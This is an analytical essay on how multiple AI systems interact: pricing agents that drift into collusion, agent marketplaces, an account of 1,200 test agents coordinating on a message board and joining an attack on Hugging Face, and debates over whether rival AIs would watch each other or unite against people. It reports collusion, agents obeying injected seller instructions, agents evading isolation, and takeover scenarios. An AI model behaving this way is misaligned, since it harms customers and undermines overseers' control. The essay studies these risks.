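Language models avoid both problems with Q-learning because they are already trained and can cope with unfamiliar situations. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, therefore repeated the experiment with language models as the sellers. After each round, a model saw both prices and its own sales. Its instructions were to maximise long-term profit. They didn't mention collusion, retaliation or price wars, or that the competitor was also a machine.

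Prices quickly settled well above the competitive level. Small changes to the wording of the instructions had a large effect. Repeating that the model should focus on long-term profit led the two sellers to earn nearly as much as a monopoly. Adding that a lower price might sell more led to lower prices, though they were still above the competitive level.

A language model writes out its reasoning before it chooses a price, so the researchers could test whether that reasoning affected prices. They paused a run, replaced the model's latest reasoning with a passage from another run about avoiding price wars, and let it continue. The model then chose substantially higher prices. So the fear of a price war, or at least text expressing it, helped keep prices up.

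In the latest version of the study, from August 2026, Fish and colleagues report the same pattern with the newer GPT-5.2 and when the two sellers use different algorithms. They note that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. That doesn't show that the airlines' tools collude, and a laboratory market with a fixed set of sellers is much simpler than air travel. A new airline that wanted passengers quickly could break the pattern.

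It is debatable whether high prices that nobody planned count as collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) follows a common definition, which requires only that prices are above the competitive level and that nobody designed the algorithm to collude. This definition makes sense for customers, who pay the same whatever the seller intended, but it is awkward for courts because competition law mostly requires an agreement. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department has already warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

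Rivals can also stop competing by dividing up the market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models sold several products and chose how much of each to supply. Without being told to, they tended to specialise in different products and leave the rest to their rival. In the ecological model, specialising lets competitors coexist because it lowers both coefficients. But customers then face a small monopoly for each product. A world with many AI systems can therefore be stable and peaceful because the systems no longer compete for the people they serve.

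### Markets where agents do the shopping

The pricing experiments have AI sellers but no AI buyers. Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft Research included both in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. Each customer agent had a request, such as a restaurant meal with certain dishes, and had to find a suitable business, talk to it and pay.

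The best models did well when the search tool gave them good options, but every model was too ready to accept the first offer it received. As a result, a quick reply was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as a better offer. If real customers used such agents, businesses would have a strong reason to spend money on replying faster. Some of the weaker models also followed instructions that dishonest sellers had hidden in their messages, and sent all their payments to those sellers.

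In December 2025, Anthropic ran Project Deal, a smaller market with real goods. Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, making 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total. In parallel runs, some employees had a stronger version of Claude than others. The stronger agents got better prices, but the people with weaker agents didn't notice they were doing worse.

The agents in both markets stayed separate, with no duel or fusion, and most of them got something they wanted. But speed counted for more than quality, and people with weaker agents lost money to people with stronger ones. Neither problem would make a good film plot. Both markets were short experiments. Agents that dealt with each other for years could learn to keep prices high, or they could learn whom to trust, as the Minds in *Excession* do.

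### About 1,200 agents on a message board

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to communicate through a shared message board. They were among tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had started on a set of security tests. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

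The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. The agents agreed on signals such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with each other, but they sometimes still conflicted. Some risked failing their own tests to get information that would help the rest.

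The 1,200 agents ran on at least two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI hadn't released. With so few models, many of the agents must have been nearly identical, and all of them had the same maker and the same controller.

That makes it hard to say how many AI systems took part. Each agent began with its own test to pass, so a strict reader could count 1,200 separate aims. But the agents that gave up their own chances for the group behaved more like members of Shulman's superorganism, which counts as a single agent. The agents as a whole probably started as many systems and moved some way towards being one, without anything like the merger in *Neuromancer*.

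This was collusion as Hammond and colleagues use the term, which covers any cooperation between agents that people don't want, whether or not the agents are rivals. The case should worry anyone who assumes that separate agents will stay separate because their maker intended it. But it provides little evidence about agents from competing companies, which would have less in common and more reason to distrust each other.

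### Harm that no system intends

The agents on the message board acted deliberately, but other groups of programs have caused trouble that none of them intended.

In 2011, two sellers on Amazon offered the same biology textbook for about $24 million. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out why from the daily price changes. One seller's program always charged 0.9983 times the other's price, to be slightly cheaper. The other program charged 1.2706 times the first's price, probably because that seller didn't own the book and planned to buy the rival's copy if an order came in. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they raised the price by about 27% every round, so a book that started at $100 would pass $23 million after 52 rounds.

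A similar thing can happen to information. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with jokes. After each rewrite, they checked how many factual questions about the original a reader could still answer. The share fell from about 96% to less than 60% by the eighth version. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones would presumably lose less each time, but even a 2% loss per rewrite adds up to 15% after eight.

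The textbook's price was harmless because nobody paid it. On 6 May 2010, American shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes, while trading programs bought and sold at nearly eight times the previous day's volume. Later studies concluded that the fastest programs made the crash worse by reacting to each other's trades, though they didn't start it. People were too slow to intervene, but a rule that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had built into its software helped by stopping trading in one important contract for five seconds. The contract's price steadied and then began to recover, although many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes.

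## Would a rival AI protect people from a dangerous one?

*Person of Interest* and *Colossus* suggest opposite answers. In the series, people are safer because the Machine opposes Samaritan, while in the film the Soviet computer sides with the American one and both governments lose. Noessel admires both. He ranked the titles in his survey by a mixture of scientific accuracy and reviews, and *Person of Interest* came first and *Colossus* third.

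People who think about real AI disagree in much the same way. Some hope that a well-meaning AI, or even a jealous one, would restrain a dangerous one. Others expect powerful AIs to have more to gain from each other than from people.

### Brin's three clichés

David Brin, an astrophysicist and science fiction novelist, has defended the hopeful view for about ten years. He thinks most people who build AI take at least one of three futures for granted. He lists them in *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?* (2024), a collection of short essays in *Reason* magazine by Brin, Robin Hanson, Mike Godwin and others.

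Brin describes three futures for AI and thinks all of them end badly. In the first, about two dozen companies and governments go on controlling AI, like feudal lords in rival castles. In the second, AI spreads without limit through the world's networks, like an invasive species. In the third, all the AIs merge into a single absolute ruler like Skynet. He calls these futures clichés because science fiction and human history are full of them.

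In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), he complains more specifically that none of them allows real rivalry between AIs. A company's AI serves the company, a formless mass of software has no separate AIs to compete, and Skynet has no equals. The complaint is least convincing about the company-owned castles, since companies already compete hard through their AIs. But a company that finds a fault in its own AI has a reason to hide it, and the AI, which the company controls, can't report it.

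### Paying AIs to inform on each other

Brin instead proposes what he calls reciprocal accountability, in which powerful parties expose each other's wrongdoing because they gain by it. In an earlier essay, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, he reaches this idea by rejecting the usual remedies. He doubts that people will give up AI or regulate it tightly unless a disaster frightens them into it. He also has little faith in building ethics into machines, because priests have preached at tyrants for thousands of years without much effect, and he says robots clever enough to interpret their rules will turn into lawyers.

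He argues that competition under fair rules, in markets, democracy, science, courts and sports, is what restrained kings and monopolists. So he thinks anyone who fears an AI like Skynet should create "rivals who are just as smart" and give them a reason to stop it. He wants more AIs, provided they are independent, roughly equal and rewarded for holding each other to account.

Under the plan in Brin's 2023 essay, the most powerful AIs would need separate identities. They would earn memory, processing power or other resources by exposing each other's faults. Those that grew while behaving well could reproduce by splitting into smaller AIs, so that none became too big to compete fairly. Brin admits that this last part could be tricky.

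A bad reputation can hurt an AI only if people can identify it. Suppose an AI that manages a bank's loans starts hiding losses. The bank's staff may not notice, but a rival AI might, and it would earn computing time by reporting the fraud. The dishonest AI would lose no business, however, if it could reappear under another name. Brin therefore suggests that people refuse to deal with any AI that can't show identification, much as they already do with strangers who want their trust.

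He expects people to keep some influence even over AIs much cleverer than they are. AIs in close competition would look for allies, and the resources people control might decide which AI wins. People would sometimes be tricked, but other AIs would have a reason to warn them.

Brin names *Person of Interest* as a rare Hollywood example of equally brilliant computers holding each other back. The series fits his plan only loosely, because the Machine and Samaritan both work in secret and nobody rewards either for exposing the other. They also aren't equals, since the Machine loses every simulated fight. The series better supports Brin's point about human allies, because Samaritan falls only after Finch releases his virus.

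In *Colossus*, the two machines start talking in a language nobody else can read, and this secrecy would bother Brin most. He argued in an interview with Gizmodo that the disasters in Michael Crichton's novels happen because somebody rushes a technology in secret, where critics can't examine it.

### A regulator over the rivals

In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brin concedes that AIs can easily divide themselves into independent units but may find it hard to stay divided and sincerely compete, a difficulty his shorter essays treat only briefly. An AI that already dominates would also find rivals inconvenient.

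Brin offers such an AI a reason to tolerate them anyway. It will notice that the universe seems empty of other civilisations, and may conclude that most ended up under a single stagnant power. The argument is weak because there are many other explanations for this apparent emptiness. Brin himself says that rule from the top brings stability, which may be all that a cautious AI wants.

In the 2026 essay, Brin also allows for an "overmind", a supervisor that enforces the rules and otherwise leaves the competitors alone. He accepts that competition collapses without regulation. In the 2023 essay, he quotes, and fully agrees with, a commenter on his blog who warned of an arms race between AIs and said that competitive games need referees.

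Another commenter, Michael C. Rush, gave a chatbot called Pi half of an article by Brin setting out the plan, and posted its criticisms. One was that some AIs might resist being watched. Brin replied that human criminals and oligarchs try to do that too. Pi's solution was for the AIs to share goals and databases, which would remove the rivalry that the plan depends on. When Rush asked who would set the standards, Pi suggested a governing body, but added that somebody would have to oversee that body too, which it called almost an infinite regress.

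A regulator strong enough to break up any AI that grew too powerful would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, so Bostrom and Brin may disagree less than they seem to. It would also raise the same worry as Consensus-1, the treaty enforcer in the AI Futures Project's scenario. Brin needs a regulator that could stop a takeover but would not carry one out itself, which is close to the problem he set out to solve.

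### Do experts want AIs that balance each other?

In *Untold AI*, Noessel lists what AI experts recommend, drawing on nine books and public statements. One recommendation, much like Brin's, is that we must build artificial superintelligences "that balance each other, to avoid an intelligence monopoly".

It isn't clear which of the nine sources the instruction came from. One is the set of principles that the Future of Life Institute published after a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California. The last principle is that superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization", but a single AI could satisfy that. Another source is Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which discusses worlds with several superintelligences at length without recommending that anyone build such a world. Noessel may have condensed the instruction from such discussions himself. He calls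 the process "lossy compression" and says it rests on his interpretation, so the list is weak evidence that experts want rival superintelligences.

When Sam Altman and Elon Musk announced OpenAI in December 2015, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs would probably work to stop the occasional bad one, just as most people help to restrain the few who are dangerous. Nick Bostrom examined this hope in a 2017 paper on openness in AI development and found it doubtful.

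### Why the rivals might side with each other

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless somebody stops its development, argues in his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin" that rival AIs wouldn't protect people. He imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing a world with people. The natural result, he writes, is that they "cooperate with each other but not with humanity". He reasons that they could check each other's promises by studying each other's code, and that people would be left out of the deal because they can't do the same.

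*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a response to Yudkowsky, describes the ideal version of such a deal, which is much like the merger Dai proposed. Once the AIs have adopted a shared goal, they are no longer rivals with a reason to inform on each other.

Until they can make such a deal, having many AIs helps Brin's case. Suppose some AIs plot to seize a prize worth 100, with an 80% chance of success, and will share it equally. With four AIs, the plot is worth 20 to each, so a reward of 5 for exposing it is too small to tempt any of them. With forty, the plot is worth only 2 to each, so any of them would do better to report it, and one informer is enough. This assumes that each AI cares about its own share, that forty AIs are no more likely to succeed than four, and that people will still be able to pay the reward.

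The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can fairly easily keep AI systems from colluding against them. He expects AI to develop as a large collection of services. Each would do a limited job, such as designing a part or checking the design for faults, and together they could do whatever a superintelligence could. Services with different knowledge and jobs, little contact and no shared history would struggle to coordinate a deception, because it would fail if any of them told the truth.

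The usual objection to Drexler is that companies won't stop at services. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that an AI that acts on its own will beat one that only advises, because the adviser has to wait for a slow human. The industry has moved at least partly toward AIs that act on their own. The case of the 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared a message board supports Drexler's account of when collusion is easy, since the agents were near copies and could talk freely. But it also suggests that developers won't necessarily keep their systems apart.

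Some history also supports Yudkowsky. European empires fought each other for centuries, but in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 their governments agreed on rules for claiming African land, without inviting any African ruler. Rivalry did protect Siam, now Thailand, which lay between British and French colonies. Each empire had something to lose if the other took Siam, so it kept its independence, though it had to give up a lot of territory.

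The AIs might also prefer decent partners. Brin cites Hanson's suggestion that AIs that aren't "repulsively evil" may attract more allies. But an AI could treat people badly and still be a reliable partner to other AIs, just as the empires kept many of their agreements with each other.

### Watchers who miss the same things

A rival AI might be willing to report a dangerous plan but fail to notice it. Suppose each AI misses one plan in ten. If their mistakes are independent, three AIs will all miss the same plan one time in a thousand. But if half of each AI's misses come from a flaw they all share, all three will miss about one plan in twenty, fifty times as many, and adding more AIs with the same flaw would hardly help.

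Brin's plan therefore depends on the diversity of designs and minds he asks for, but the market may not supply it if most agents run on the same few models.

Rewards for finding faults could also backfire. Noessel suggests a story in which Sherlock Holmes is an AI and Watson discovers that Holmes created an AI Moriarty for job security. A real AI that earned computing time by exposing other AIs' faults would have a similar incentive to plant some. This needn't ruin the plan, because police forces and security companies face the same problem and deal with it by having somebody else check the evidence.

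### Equal strength may not be enough

Even a loyal AI as capable as its opponent could fail to protect people if attacking is easier than defending. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that the spread of capable AI hackers and AI virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. If one AI helped someone release an engineered virus, another might design a vaccine within hours. But factories would still have to make billions of doses, and people would have to agree to take them, while the virus spread.

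A rival AI may protect a bank's computers much better than it protects the bank's customers from a disease. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that more investment by both sides can help attackers at first and defenders later. Software may follow this pattern because a program has a limited number of serious flaws, and a defender with enough resources might find and fix nearly all of them before an attacker could use them.

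A contest between AIs can also hurt people who have no part in it. Finch's virus destroys Samaritan but also damages computers all over the world. In one of Noessel's story ideas, escaped superintelligences fight each other while people dig burrows for shelter. Andrew Critch described a more gradual danger in 2021, in which automated companies trade and compete so successfully that they use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need. The companies restrain each other only as competitors, and none of them profits by leaving resources unused.

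### How long would a balance last?

Brin's rival AIs would have to stay close in strength to protect people. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of another chapter of Bostrom's book, explains that an AI has what Bostrom calls a "superpower", in hacking or strategy for example, only relative to other agents nearby. An AI that could break into any computer today would have no hacking superpower among equally good defenders. But according to *Utopia in the Fog*, Bostrom also holds that a self-improving AI with a large enough lead would gain a decisive advantage.

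A lead matters more when progress is faster. If two AIs both double in strength every year and one is three months ahead, the leader is about 19% stronger. If both start doubling every month, the same three-month lead makes it eight times as strong. So a gap that looks harmless now could later end the balance between them, even if the follower stays only three months behind.

The leading AI would also have a reason to protect its lead. *The Polarity Problem* starts from the idea that a power-seeking AI would use its early influence to prevent others from catching up. Its success would depend largely on whether the others were already strong enough to defend themselves. Brin's argument is therefore stronger if several AIs become dangerous at about the same time.

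Bostrom thinks even an established balance among several superintelligences could give way to a single power. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of a chapter of his book, describes two ways this could happen. One system might gain a decisive advantage from a second technological leap, or they might all unite by treaty to avoid wars and arms races. These outcomes resemble fiction's duel and fusion, although systems that unite by treaty can remain separate.

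Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments preserve the balance themselves by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to sole control of superintelligence. This plan relies on people, rather than a friendly AI, to restrain the dangerous AI's makers. The deterrent works only if governments can see how far a rival's project has got and can damage it without starting a war.

### What each side needs to be true

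| Condition | A rival protects people if | Rivals side with each other if |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | At least one strong AI gains when people do well | Every strong AI would gain by removing people from control |
| Promises | AIs can't be sure that their partners will keep quiet | AIs can check each other's promises, and people can't |
| Variety | There are many AIs with different designs and owners | There are a few AIs, or many near copies |
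| Strength | No AI or alliance can overpower the rest | The AIs together can overpower people |
| Dependence | AIs still need things that people control | AIs can run their own factories and power stations |

The hopeful view also holds only if defence doesn't take too many resources and the contest itself doesn't do too much damage. The pessimistic view doesn't depend on either condition, but it requires nearly all the strong AIs to join in, since a single powerful holdout could warn people or fight on their side. Both views could be partly right. Companies that collude to keep prices high still report each other to the authorities over other matters, and AIs might likewise collude on some things and report each other on others.

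Hanson rejects the choice, arguing in his essay for *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?* that future AIs will be our descendants rather than our rivals, so we should indulge them even if their values differ from ours and they win their conflicts with us. Brin also writes that at some point "you must trust your children", but he wants the AIs to watch each other first.

Of the conditions in the table, AIs' dependence on people probably matters most, because people can reward informers, insist on identification and break up a dominant AI only while they control something that AIs need. *Liberty by Design* points out that companies, governments and armies can't function today if their workers walk out, and that automation would remove this check. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* makes a similar point with the joke that modern people sometimes fear rejection by the Amish or by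 cats, but rarely by foragers. If AIs came to need us as little as we need foragers, our refusal to deal with them would do little to deter them.

This limits how much protection a rival AI can add. While people understand what AIs are doing and control the electricity, they can deal with a dangerous one themselves. Once people control nothing that AIs need, they have to rely on the goodwill of whichever AI is on their side. Brin's plan would be most useful in between, when AIs are too clever for people to catch them cheating but still depend on people for chips and power.
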